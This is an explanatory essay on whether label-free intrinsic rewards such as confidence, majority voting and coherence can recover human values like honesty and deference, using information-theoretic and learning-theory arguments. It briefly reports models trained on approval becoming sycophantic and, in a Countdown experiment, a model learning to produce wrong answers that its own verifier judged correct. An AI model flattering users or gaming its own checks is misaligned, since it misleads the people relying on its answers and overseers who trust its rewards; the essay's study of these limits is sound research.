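# What intrinsic training signals can reveal about human values

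## What an intrinsic signal is and where human input enters

An intrinsic training signal is a reward that a training procedure computes from a language model's own outputs, probabilities or internal states, without anyone judging whether those outputs are good. Most work on such signals concerns mathematics and other subjects with definite answers. It is less clear how much they can reveal about what people want from AI systems more generally, in particular honesty, harmlessness and deference to human correction. That depends largely on what the model has already learned from human writing, and so on what "without human input" means.

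### How human judgement usually enters training

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and may continue past the answer to a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

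Both models had already learned the president's name, and the further training mostly changed how they used it. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or concepts it already has. Lambert thinks elicitation explains many of the gains from training after the base stage, though he expects this explanation to fit light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used for the leading models.

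Any such training needs some way to specify what counts as good. This can be a label, which is a judgement attached to an example, such as "this answer is false" or "this reply is better than that one". It can also be a reward, which is a number that scores an output. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely.

Training on human preference judgements uses all of these. Developers first train the base model on questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question rather than merely continuing it. They then show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they assign scores. Since nobody could compare every output from a long training run, the developers use these judgements to train a reward model,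 which predicts which output people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### Why researchers want rewards without human judges

This arrangement depends on the quality of the judges. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026; RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) argues that human labels cost too much at the scale developers now want. It adds that once a model matches the experts in a specialised field, reliable answers to train on become hard to get, however much developers pay.

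The trouble may start well before that point. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), crowdworkers do well at labelling simple images or the sentiment of a text, but they cannot reliably say whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Experts asked to verify the output of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, caught 44% of the errors planted in it and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Checking an AI's ratings is different from rating videos unaided, but it is close to the job that people overseeing capable AI systems would have.

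In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time. A model trained on the bloggers' own reports of their gender reached about 80% accuracy, and so did a model trained with no labels. The researchers could measure this gap only because the bloggers had recorded their gender. There is usually no such record of whether a reply was honest or considerate, so a developer who trained on poor human judgements of those qualities might never learn how poor they were.

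In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues warn that training on human approval in these conditions could also produce models that tell people what they want to hear, even when it is wrong.

### Four families of intrinsic signal

Confidence signals reward a model more when it puts nearly all its probability on one next word than when it spreads the probability over many. The idea, which He and colleagues trace to 2004 work on simple classifiers, predates large language models.

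Consistency signals compare answers with each other. Some measure agreement by sampling many answers to one question and rewarding the most common one. Others measure logical consistency by checking whether answers contradict each other under a stated rule, such as that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right.

Coherence signals score a set of answers to different questions as a whole, by how well the model can predict each answer from the others. Suppose the answers are "true" or "false" marks on a list of claims. Each mark is easy to predict from the rest if the marks follow a single idea that the model has learned, such as factual accuracy, but not if they were made at random.

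Compression signals favour answers with a short description length, meaning answers that take few bits to write down under a given prior. The prior is the set of probabilities the model assigns before the training step, and probable answers get short descriptions.

These families overlap. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers across all contexts, and they prove that raising it amounts to shortening the description. All the families rely on the assumption that confident, consistent or easily predicted answers are more likely to be right. When that assumption fails, training on confidence or agreement reinforces the mistake, because it amounts to sharpening (moving probability onto outputs the model already favoured).

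### Intrinsic rewards and external checks

A reward that needs no human judges can still come from outside the model. He et al. divide label-free methods into those with intrinsic rewards, which come from the model itself, and those with external rewards, which include checks by compilers, proof checkers, game engines and scientific simulators.

External checks rely on some answers being easy to test even though they are hard to find. A mathematician may need years to prove a theorem, but the proof checker Lean can verify the finished proof in seconds. A program can test a proposed solution to an integration problem just by evaluating it numerically at a few points. These checks also stay fixed while the model changes. A compiler applies the same rules to the outputs of a strong model as to those of a weak one, whereas an intrinsic reward shifts whenever training shifts the probabilities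 it is computed from.

He and colleagues also count ordinary text as an external source. A procedure can reward a model for correctly predicting the next words of a real document without a person judging the prediction. The reward still depends on human data, because a person wrote the document.

One experiment by He and colleagues is hard to classify as intrinsic or external. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an arithmetic expression and then, under a second prompt, judged whether that expression was correct. He and colleagues group this self-verification with the external methods, because checking an expression is easier than finding one. But the reward was still an output of the model being trained, so it was intrinsic under the definition used above. Around step 200, the reward became less accurate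 as the model learned to produce wrong answers that it judged correct, which a calculator would have rejected. The reward's accuracy later recovered and settled above 0.5.

Although there is a strong case for using external checks where they exist, they cover very little of what people care about. A compiler can show that a program compiles, but no comparable procedure can show that a reply was considerate or that an AI system would let its operators switch it off. Anyone who hopes to find those properties without human judges must rely mainly on intrinsic signals.

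### Three senses of "no human input"

Researchers describe these methods as "unsupervised" or as working "without external supervision". Such words can carry three quite different claims:

- **No labels.** Nobody judged the training examples as true or false, better or worse.
- **No human-written prompts or rules.** Nobody wrote the questions, the description of the task or the constraints on acceptable answers.
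- **No human data at all.** The model never learned from anything that people wrote or did. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, comes close, although people supplied the rules of the games.

Almost every published method for language models can be described only as using "no labels". In their main experiments, which are typical, He and colleagues started from pretrained models, trained them on about 17,000 problems and measured progress against the answer keys of mathematics competitions. Even a majority vote needs a rule for extracting the final answer from the working and for deciding when two answers match. He and colleagues point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule, which limits where voting can be used.

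Some methods remove more of the human contribution. In R-Zero, one model writes problems and another solves them, so people don't have to write the problems. The problem-writing model gets the highest reward when the solving model is about 50% confident, and it loses reward for repetition. People chose both rules. Absolute Zero, a system for learning to program, uses no human-labelled problems or human-written solutions and checks its work by running code. Both systems still start from language models trained on human text.

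Qiu and colleagues ask where the supervision in a label-free method comes from, and answer that the pretrained prior already contains it. They call the optimisation step unsupervised and the whole pipeline, including pretraining, semi-supervised. This seems right, because a training step that uses no labels can work very well and still depend on what people wrote years earlier.

### The human choices inside one method

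Internal coherence maximization, the method of Wen and colleagues, shows how much can remain after the labels have gone. It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable and free of contradiction, and then trains the model on them. The absence of labels is real. The first results looked too good to the researchers, so they copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the method again, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. People nevertheless made at least these choices:

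- **The pretraining text.** The Llama and Claude base models in the experiments learned from large bodies of human writing, and any concept of truth or helpfulness that the method elicits has to be in the model already.
- **The inputs.** The researchers drew on existing collections: claims about common misconceptions, school mathematics problems, and pairs of replies to user requests. For the mathematics problems, they sampled from language models the solutions that the method then labelled. Each training set held between 2,000 and 2,600 examples.
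- **The sentence describing the task.** For the paired replies, the model had to mark as true or false the claim that response A "is more helpful and harmless than Response B".
- **The consistency rule.** For questions of fact, two different answers could not both be true. For comparisons, A could not be better than B while B was better than A.
- **The test set.** Researchers judged success against reference answers. For the paired replies, these were the majority vote of four human labels.

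Of the items on this list, the task sentence carries the most information about values, because in it people name the values that the method then applies to particular cases. If the researchers had written "more entertaining" in place of "more helpful and harmless", the same search over the same replies would presumably have returned different labels. When they scaled the method up to train a chat assistant, they built 5,000 comparisons around the words "helpful, harmless, and honest".

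The test set is a different kind of input because it isn't used in training. Without it, nobody could have told whether the labels tracked helpfulness or another equally predictable pattern.

In their shorter account, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs human input, such as a task description or a written set of principles, because on its own it gives limited control over the model's behaviour. In the paper, they add that people would still have to check whether the model interprets such principles as intended.

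### Honesty, harmlessness and deference

A developer who writes "honest" or "harmless" into a task sentence relies on the model having learned roughly what people mean by the word. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains at length what it means by such words in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its models to have. Anthropic uses the text in training, and expects Claude to reason in human concepts by default because human writing was such a large part of Claude's training.

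Honesty is saying what one believes. Someone who dislikes a present but tells the giver they love it is being dishonest, even if they mean it kindly. Many people accept such white lies, but Anthropic asks Claude not to tell them. Truthfulness is saying what is true, so a person who sincerely gives the wrong closing time for a shop is honest but not truthful. Anthropic uses "truthful" differently, to mean asserting only what one believes. A researcher can test for truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, but testing for honesty requires comparing it with the speaker's beliefs, which an observer usually cannot see.

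Harmlessness means avoiding harm to the user and to everyone else, including harm that other people would do with the model's help. Anthropic compares the model to a building contractor, who follows the client's wishes but keeps to the safety codes that protect other people. Many cases need more judgement than a code can supply. One of Anthropic's examples is the question of which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or careful, the information is easy to find, and an answer may prevent an accident. A request for step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home calls for more caution, although the chemistry is the same. The judgement depends on who is likely to be asking, how severe and reversible the harm would be, and whether the people at risk have consented. Refusing to answer can also do harm.

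Deference is accepting correction, instruction or shutdown from the people entitled to give it. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of the constitution, sets out a minimal form of it for Claude, which should not actively undermine properly authorised people who act as a check on AI systems, for instance by telling it to stop. Anthropic gives this priority over being broadly ethical, but says it does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic. A learner driver shows deference if she brakes when her instructor tells her to, even though she thinks the road is clear. She can argue afterwards, and she need not obey a passenger who shouts from the back seat.

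## Why a signal without outside information cannot single out human values

A task sentence containing the word "honest" works only if the model already has some idea of what people mean by it. A model that had learned nothing from people would have no such idea, and there is a short argument that no intrinsic signal could supply one. The information part of the argument concerns how far a trained model can reflect human values at all, and the symmetry part concerns whether a signal can distinguish a set of judgements from its exact opposite. The mathematics is not in dispute, but the premises are stronger than they look, and language models trained on human text do not satisfy all of them.

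### The information argument

V stands for human values, which the argument treats as unknown because someone who had never met people would have to spread probability over many things that people might want. M is the model before the training step. X is the set of unlabelled inputs, such as questions without marked answers. P is the trained policy, the rule the model uses after the training step to turn inputs into outputs.

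The mutual information I(V;P) measures how much knowing the policy P would reduce uncertainty about what people value, V. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. I(V;P) is zero if studying every detail of the policy would not help someone guess what people value. I(V;M,X) measures how much knowing both the original model M and the inputs X would reduce the same uncertainty.

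Now suppose that training uses only M, X and chance. Chance covers such things as the random sampling of outputs, and it must have no connection with V. Then

I(V;P) ≤ I(V;M,X)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. P, M and X together contain at least as much information about V as P alone. But P adds no information about V beyond what M and X contain, because it is computed from them with only some added randomness unrelated to V. So P alone cannot contain more information about V than M and X do.

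Training a model M on data X with an intrinsic signal cannot give the model more information about human values than M and X already contain. If M is a network with random weights and X is a list of arithmetic problems, that amount is zero. The limit applies to confidence, agreement, coherence, description length and any intrinsic signal not yet invented, because all of them are computed from M and X alone.

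Repeated training on a model's own output doesn't help either. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a model that repeatedly generates its own training data and learns from them. They prove that in each round neither the new data nor the updated model can contain more information about the target capability than the model had when the round began. Over many rounds, this information can only stay level or fall unless something enters from outside, such as external data or verified answers.

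Some recent methods come close to meeting the premise. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), people supply only the names of broad subjects, such as "Abstract Algebra", and the model writes the questions, reasoning and candidate answers. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and Baraniuk (2026) did not supply even subject names. They trained base models on text that the models had generated from only the marker that opens a document, so X was in effect empty.

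Some of those models still improved. They gained most from their own text, and more from a related model's text than from the text of a stronger model with different training. If they had been learning something new from the text, we would expect the stronger model's text to have helped more. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the training amplified what each model had already learned.

### How outside information gets in

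Researchers can easily break the premise without noticing. A task sentence that mentions harmlessness carries information about V, and a rule that a researcher chose because she knows how good answers behave does too, so both have to count as part of X. Selection among trained models also has to count. If developers run a label-free method eight times and keep the model that human judges like best, their choice can carry up to three bits, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one run out of eight.

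An external check raises the limit on what a model can learn only for the subjects it bears on. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a self-training loop "information-open" while a verifier, a rubric, an environment or a fixed teacher model supplies task-relevant information that the model lacks. By that standard, a loop can be open for mathematics but closed for values. A proof checker is external to the model, but its verdicts would be the same whatever people cared about. A rubric describing considerate replies would raise the limit for values, but only because a person wrote it.

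### The symmetry argument

Suppose a procedure sorts replies into two groups and labels one good and the other bad. Swapping the labels gives a second labelling with the same groups. If a signal gives both labellings the same score, a procedure that maximises the signal can only choose between them by chance or by some quirk unrelated to values. More data won't help, because every new example adds the same amount to both scores.

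Confidence alone cannot single out human values. A classifier that is 99% sure that insults are good is as confident as one that is 99% sure they are bad.

Whether logical consistency can settle the polarity depends on the rule. Under the rule that Wen and colleagues used for questions of fact, two different answers cannot both be true. For a sum with the right answer 12 and the wrong answers 15 and 17, the correct labelling obeys this rule, but the reversed labelling breaks it by marking both 15 and 17 true. The rule can settle the polarity because it contains a fact about truth that a person supplied, namely that a sum has at most one right answer and any number of wrong ones.

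The rule for comparing pairs of replies on helpfulness and harmlessness was that A and B cannot each be better than the other. Swapping every "A is better" with "B is better" creates no contradiction, so the rule could not distinguish better from worse. That distinction had to come from the model and the task sentence.

Appealing to simplicity has a similar problem, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued about attempts to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

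### Counting the missing bits

Suppose a developer has a thousand pairs of replies and wants to reward the more considerate reply in each. The model can also sort the pairs by length, formality, optimism, humour, caution, factual detail or agreement with the user. Suppose all eight features are unrelated, split the pairs equally well and get equal scores from the intrinsic signal. Choosing one of the eight takes three bits of information. A fourth bit sets the polarity, which is whether the considerate reply counts as better or worse. There are therefore sixteen candidate labellings, and a procedure with no outside information picks the right one with probability 1/16.

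Four bits is little information, and four labels would supply it if the developer could always find a pair on which the remaining candidates split evenly. With randomly chosen pairs, the first label rules out the mirror image of the right labelling, but each of the other fourteen wrong candidates has an even chance of matching any given label. The developer then needs nine labels to bring the chance that a wrong candidate remains below 5%.

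The developer needs more labels to get the same four bits when the judges are unreliable. A label from someone who is right 60% of the time, like the annotators who tried to tell which blog posts men had written, provides only about 0.03 bits, so the developer would need at least 138 such labels.

The model's existing associations also affect how much outside information the developer needs. If p is the probability that the procedure gives to the right labelling before any outside help, the missing information is log₂(1/p) bits. If the procedure gives sixteen candidate labellings equal probability, p is 1/16 and four bits are missing. If pretraining has already put half the probability on the right labelling, only one bit is missing. But if the model strongly associates "better" with "longer", p might be 1/64, and the developer would need six bits, two more than with equal probabilities.

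The number of bits needed to single out one feature grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a million equally good candidates would take about twenty bits. This helps explain how a few words in a task sentence can pick out a concept the model already has. The count probably understates the difficulty for real values, because judging harm involves weighing severity against likelihood and consent. Somebody has to specify those weights as well as the features, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

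### What learning theory says about unlabelled data

Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover studied a simplified version of the polarity problem in two papers of 1995 and 1996, in which examples come from two classes, each with its own distribution. For example, a statistician who measures the beaks of enough birds from two species can work out both distributions and the best dividing line between them, but not which distribution belongs to which species. Without labels, her error rate in naming a new bird's species is one half.

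One labelled bird reduces the error rate to 2R(1 − R), where R is the error rate of the best possible classifier. With probability 1 − R, the labelled bird falls on its own species' side of the line, so she names the two sides correctly and errs at rate R. With probability R, it falls on the other side, so she swaps the names and errs at rate 1 − R. If R is 5%, a single label reduces her error rate from 50% to 9.5%. With further labels, the error rate approaches R exponentially fast. The unlabelled birds provide nearly all the information she needs, but she can't use it to identify the species without a label.

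She could also name the species without a label if she knew which was more common, but that knowledge would come from outside the measurements. Similarly, a developer adds outside information to a procedure by specifying that most replies are harmless.

This result depends on the unlabelled data revealing the right classes. The survey *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) attributes such exponential rates to strong assumptions about the data. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied how much unlabelled data helps without those assumptions. They gave the learner the exact distribution of inputs, the most that unlabelled data could reveal, and counted the labels it would still need, in the worst case, to learn a threshold on a line, such as the temperature above which a component fails.

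A learner that knows nothing about the distribution needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels to get its error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Knowing the distribution perfectly reduces this number by a factor of about two at best. For 1% error and 95% confidence, the formulas give 300 labels without that knowledge and 185 with it.

The proof works because a threshold on a line is still a threshold after the line is stretched. Any smooth distribution of inputs can be stretched until the inputs are evenly spread, so the original bunching gave no information about where the threshold was. The learner can only use the distribution to place its guess in the middle of the remaining gap, with half of the gap's inputs on each side, instead of at one end.

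Ben-David and colleagues also showed that a reasonable assumption can put the boundary between classes in the wrong place. Many methods draw it where the data are sparsest. For two bell-shaped classes of different widths, this gave an error rate of about 21%, against 17% for the best boundary. In another example, the best boundary ran through the point where the data were densest. A statistician who knew that both classes were bell-shaped could avoid these mistakes, but she could not have learned their shape from the unlabelled data.

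They conjectured that, for any class of rules, unlabelled data never reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Mey and Loog report that this fails in general, though something close to it holds for classes of limited complexity when one of the rules is exactly right. In one counterexample, each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label copies the digit at one unknown position. All but a few positions nearly always hold a zero, but which ones do so varies from case to case. A learner with plenty of unlabelled strings can identify these mostly-zero positions and ignore them, since a label copied from one of them would nearly always be zero anyway. It then needs only a limited number of labels to choose among the remaining positions, whereas no fixed number is enough in every case for a learner without the unlabelled strings.

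Singh et al. (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, identify large classes of problems in which unlabelled data help substantially. *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* considers a learner who must find which of n binary features determines the label, like the developer with the considerate replies. Knowing the input distribution can then reduce the number of labels needed by a factor proportional to log n, although it saves nothing if every possible rule is a candidate. Qiu and colleagues add that the constant in the worst-case result can be large for high-dimensional data, and suggest that language models benefit from this.

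A learner can do without labels only under an assumption that already ties the labels to the inputs. Mey and Loog describe one constructed problem where the inputs alone determine the best classifier, because the problem's design includes that tie.

### Information is not the same as usable knowledge

The data-processing inequality does not account for how hard it is to work something out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted text. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the standard theory the encrypted and plain versions carry the same information about, say, an enemy's plans. In practice, a reader can learn nothing from the encrypted version.

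Their alternative measures how much better an observer can predict Y after seeing X, when the observer may use only a fixed family of prediction methods F:

I_F(X→Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|X)

H_F(Y) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any method in F can achieve without seeing X, and H_F(Y|X) is the lowest with X. If F contains every possible method, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If F contains only methods for reading natural language, the difference is close to zero for the encrypted text and rises once someone decrypts it. Usable information can therefore grow through computation alone. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

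In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) started with random rows of 64 black or white cells and updated each row 48 times by a fixed rule, in which a cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. One rule produced a repetitive pattern that the models mastered quickly, and another produced what looked like noise, on which they made no progress. Under a third rule, rule 54, the models kept improving as they received more computing power. In every case a few lines of code had generated the final row from the first, so the final row contained no new information in the standard sense, but rule 54 still produced a good deal for a learner with limited computing power to learn.

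Performance can therefore improve even when a training loop cannot gain information. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero's problem-writing and problem-solving models for fifteen rounds of mathematics. Accuracy rose until the fourth round and later declined, although by their theorem the loop could not have gained information about mathematics at any point. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) likewise argues that extra computation can improve access to the information in the inputs but cannot add to it.

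The same could happen with values. A base model may have learned a good deal about what people find considerate from novels and advice columns, and still continue a rude message with another rude message. If an intrinsic signal led the model to act on this knowledge, the policy would be far more useful to people, but I(V;P) would still be no higher than I(V;M,X).

### What pretraining changes

I(V;M) was zero for the random network, but it is large for a model trained on human text because people often write about what they admire, regret and forbid.

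Learning theory suggests why text is a good place to look for human values. Mey and Loog describe work on the direction of cause and effect in unlabelled data. If the inputs cause the labels, then under the assumptions of that work, knowing more about the inputs reveals nothing about how to label them, but it can if the labels cause the inputs. For example, patients' symptoms may reveal distinct illnesses, because illnesses cause symptoms. People's values help cause what they write, so human text may reveal something about those values in the same way. Replies sampled from a model with random weights would not, since nobody's values helped produce them.

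Pretraining also breaks the symmetry. The symmetry argument holds only if a signal gives a labelling and its mirror image the same score, and a signal computed from a pretrained model may not. Such a model assigns a higher probability to "helpful" as a description of a kind reply than of a cruel one, because people use the word that way. Suppose someone had swapped "good" with "bad", and every other such pair of words, throughout the pretraining text. The same training procedure, run on the resulting model with the same task sentence, would presumably return the mirror image of the usual labels, because the polarity comes from the text.

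When the text gives no hint about which preference is intended, the signal again cannot distinguish it from the alternatives. When Wen and colleagues tried to recover an invented taste in poems, the labels were no better than chance.

A large I(V;M) is not enough by itself, however. The model also learns from the same text how flatterers talk, what hypocrites say in public and how villains in novels justify themselves. The text also records the values of people who disagree with each other, so there may be several versions of V that a signal could bring out. The inequality allows P to reflect what people value, but does not guarantee that training on a given signal will produce such a policy.

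### The comparison with AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the obvious counterexample. It became superhuman at chess without seeing a single human game, so a model might likewise become good without human judgements. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to argue that standard information theory misses something important. On the standard account, AlphaZero has learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess and its learning algorithm are both short to describe. Yet the trained network holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the worth of pieces.

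The concept of usable information resolves the puzzle. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and someone with unlimited time could work it out from them. So the rules already contain all the information there is about good chess. Self-play turns that information into a form a player can use within seconds, which doesn't violate the inequality.

But AlphaZero's rules include the winning condition, which people supplied. If the programmers had kept the legal moves but declared that the checkmated player wins, the same algorithm, after the same amount of self-play, would have become an expert at getting itself checkmated. The two games differ by one bit, and no amount of play could reveal which one the programmers meant. If they had supplied no winning condition, AlphaZero would have had nothing to improve at.

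For human values, the winning condition is missing. Self-play could make a model better at pursuing a goal it already has, and perhaps at working out what a stated principle implies for a hard case, but the model could not learn from it which goal people would endorse. The comparison with chess would be closer if all careful reasoners would converge on the same moral truth, as some philosophers believe, because morality could then be derived, as good chess can.

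### What survives

An intrinsic signal can draw out information about human values that the model or the inputs already contain and make it much more usable, but it cannot add any. If the model and the inputs leave two labellings equally likely, no intrinsic signal can pick the correct one more reliably than chance.

This is a claim about what anyone could rely on, because mutual information is an average over all the values that people might have had. A single run can still find the right labelling by luck, as one run in sixteen would with the considerate replies, but nobody could tell which run that was without outside information.

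The claim also applies only to training. A finished model can learn more about V by asking its users what they want, but then the users are supplying the information.

For a model that has read a large share of what people have written, the limit on what an intrinsic signal can reveal may be too high to matter much. If so, the practical difficulty is finding a signal that elicits what the model knows about values rather than some other pattern it can predict just as easily.

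## Confidence and agreement as rewards

Confidence and agreement are the simplest signals that might elicit what a model has learned. Researchers have tested them mostly on mathematics, where they can use an answer key to check whether training brought out correct answers or something else. Values have no answer key, so the mathematics experiments are the best available evidence of what the two signals reinforce.

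### How to score confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let π_t(v) be the probability of token v at position t, given the question and the text so far, and let n be the number of tokens in the response.

The most direct reward is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote:

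P(y) = π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … × πₙ(yₙ)

Every extra token lowers this product, so some researchers use the average log-probability, (1/n) log P(y), which doesn't fall merely because a response is long.

Token entropy takes in the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that the model did not write. The entropy H_t = −Σ_v π_t(v) log π_t(v) is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The reward is the average entropy with a minus sign:

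r = −(1/n) Σ_t H_t

Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution U, which gives all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

r = (1/n) Σ_t KL(U‖π_t), where KL(U‖π_t) = Σ_v (1/V) log(1/(V·π_t(v)))

These rewards usually rise together, but they can differ on which of two predictions is more confident. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.24 bits and a self-certainty of 2.99 bits. A model that gives two tokens 49.9% each and the others 0.1% each has a higher entropy, 1.02 bits, which indicates less confidence. But its self-certainty is also higher, at 3.48 bits, which indicates more confidence, because self-certainty mostly reflects how little probability the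 model gives to the unlikely tokens.

Majority voting, the usual way to reward agreement, doesn't use these probabilities. Each of N responses to the same question gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 if it isn't. The most common answer needs only more votes than any other, so the "majority" can be well under half of the responses.

### Why the favoured answer is often right

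Since these rewards cannot add information, any improvement has to come from knowledge that the model has but does not readily use. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest that some of this knowledge is in the probabilities the model assigns to responses. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can be extremely hard because there are too many candidates to check.

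Suppose a model starts a response with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. After A, it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each full response has probability 0.06. After B, it continues in one particular way with probability 0.9, so that full response has probability 0.36. A procedure that picks the most likely token at each step will start with A and miss the most likely full response.

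Huang and colleagues therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave better answers than picking the most likely token at each step. When Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered mathematics problems, its correct responses tended to have noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Sharpening trains the model to produce high-probability responses directly, so it doesn't have to sample dozens for each question.

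They also prove a lower limit on the number of samples needed, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the average of 1/P(y*), where y* is the model's most probable response. If the model gives that response a probability of one in a thousand, training needs roughly a thousand samples just to come across it.

The reason for rewarding agreement is similar. Many correct lines of reasoning lead to the same final answer, whereas arithmetic mistakes tend to lead to different ones. But some mistakes are common, and these lead to the same wrong answer.

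*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The sample may by chance miss the answer the model is most likely to give, or that answer may be wrong. Taking more samples fixes only the first problem, because they all come from the same model and share its bias. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 samples will be right about 98% of the time. If it answers correctly 40% of the time, the vote will be right about 2% of the time, and more samples will make it worse. Both cases produce a split of about 60 to 40, so they can't be told apart from the votes alone.

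### Test-time reinforcement learning

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues turned majority voting into a training method they called test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions it will have to answer, without seeing their answers. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. In their runs, the model wrote 64 responses to each problem, and the most common final answer became the provisional label. The update used 32 of these responses and rewarded those that matched the label. The vote was then repeated, so the label could change during training.

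The update usually follows group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

*TRUER* (2026) gives an example with 32 responses, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 give the right answer and 4 give other wrong answers. The average reward is 18/32, or about 0.56. Each of the 18 responses then gets a score of about +0.88, and each of the other 14 gets about −1.13. The update therefore discourages each of the 10 right responses as much as each of the 4 other wrong ones. If all 32 had given the same answer, right or wrong, every score would have been zero and the model would have learned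 nothing from the vote.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues work out where repeated majority voting leads. They start from a standard objective in which the model earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

maximise E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

A large β makes movement expensive. The best policy under this objective has a known form: take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Under majority voting, r is 1 for responses that give the majority answer and 0 for the rest. So if the majority answer has a share p of the probability before the update, its share after the best possible update is

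p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer has a share of 0.40, the right answer has 0.35, and other answers split the remaining 0.25. The wrong answer has the largest share, so its probability is multiplied by e (about 2.72) before rescaling.

| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Right answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
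| Other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Three updates have raised the wrong answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.93, although it started only five percentage points ahead. Each update multiplies the leading answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), regardless of the size of the lead. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the right answer had started at 0.40 and the wrong one at 0.35, the right answer would have reached 0.93 instead.

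He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 under two assumptions.

The first is that the majority stays the same throughout. This is reasonable when the number of samples is very large. He et al. tested it on four problems with 1,024 samples per vote, and the majority never changed in 50 steps of training. Its share started between 7% and 15% and ended between 98.5% and 99.8%. But their main experiments used eight samples per vote. In the example above, if many different answers share the remaining 0.25, the right answer would win an eight-sample vote about 36% of the time and tie for first place about 16% of the time. Winning a few early votes by chance could give it a lasting majority. Without a stable majority, training would probably still converge on a single answer, but chance would help decide which one.

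The second assumption is that training is effective, meaning that every update raises the majority's share. This is too weak as stated, because the share could rise by smaller and smaller steps and stall at 0.7. The proof actually makes a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best possible update. The speed of convergence depends on that fraction, and the speeds in the table hold only if every update covers the full distance.

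The derivation also resets the reference to the current model in each round. If the reference had stayed at the original model, the wrong answer's share would have stopped at 0.64. The choice of reference makes little difference in practice, because developers use much weaker penalties. He et al. tried β = 0.005, for which e^(1/β) is an 87-digit number, so even a fixed reference would allow near-certainty. That penalty delayed the decline in their experiments by only about 40 steps, and most of their runs had no penalty.

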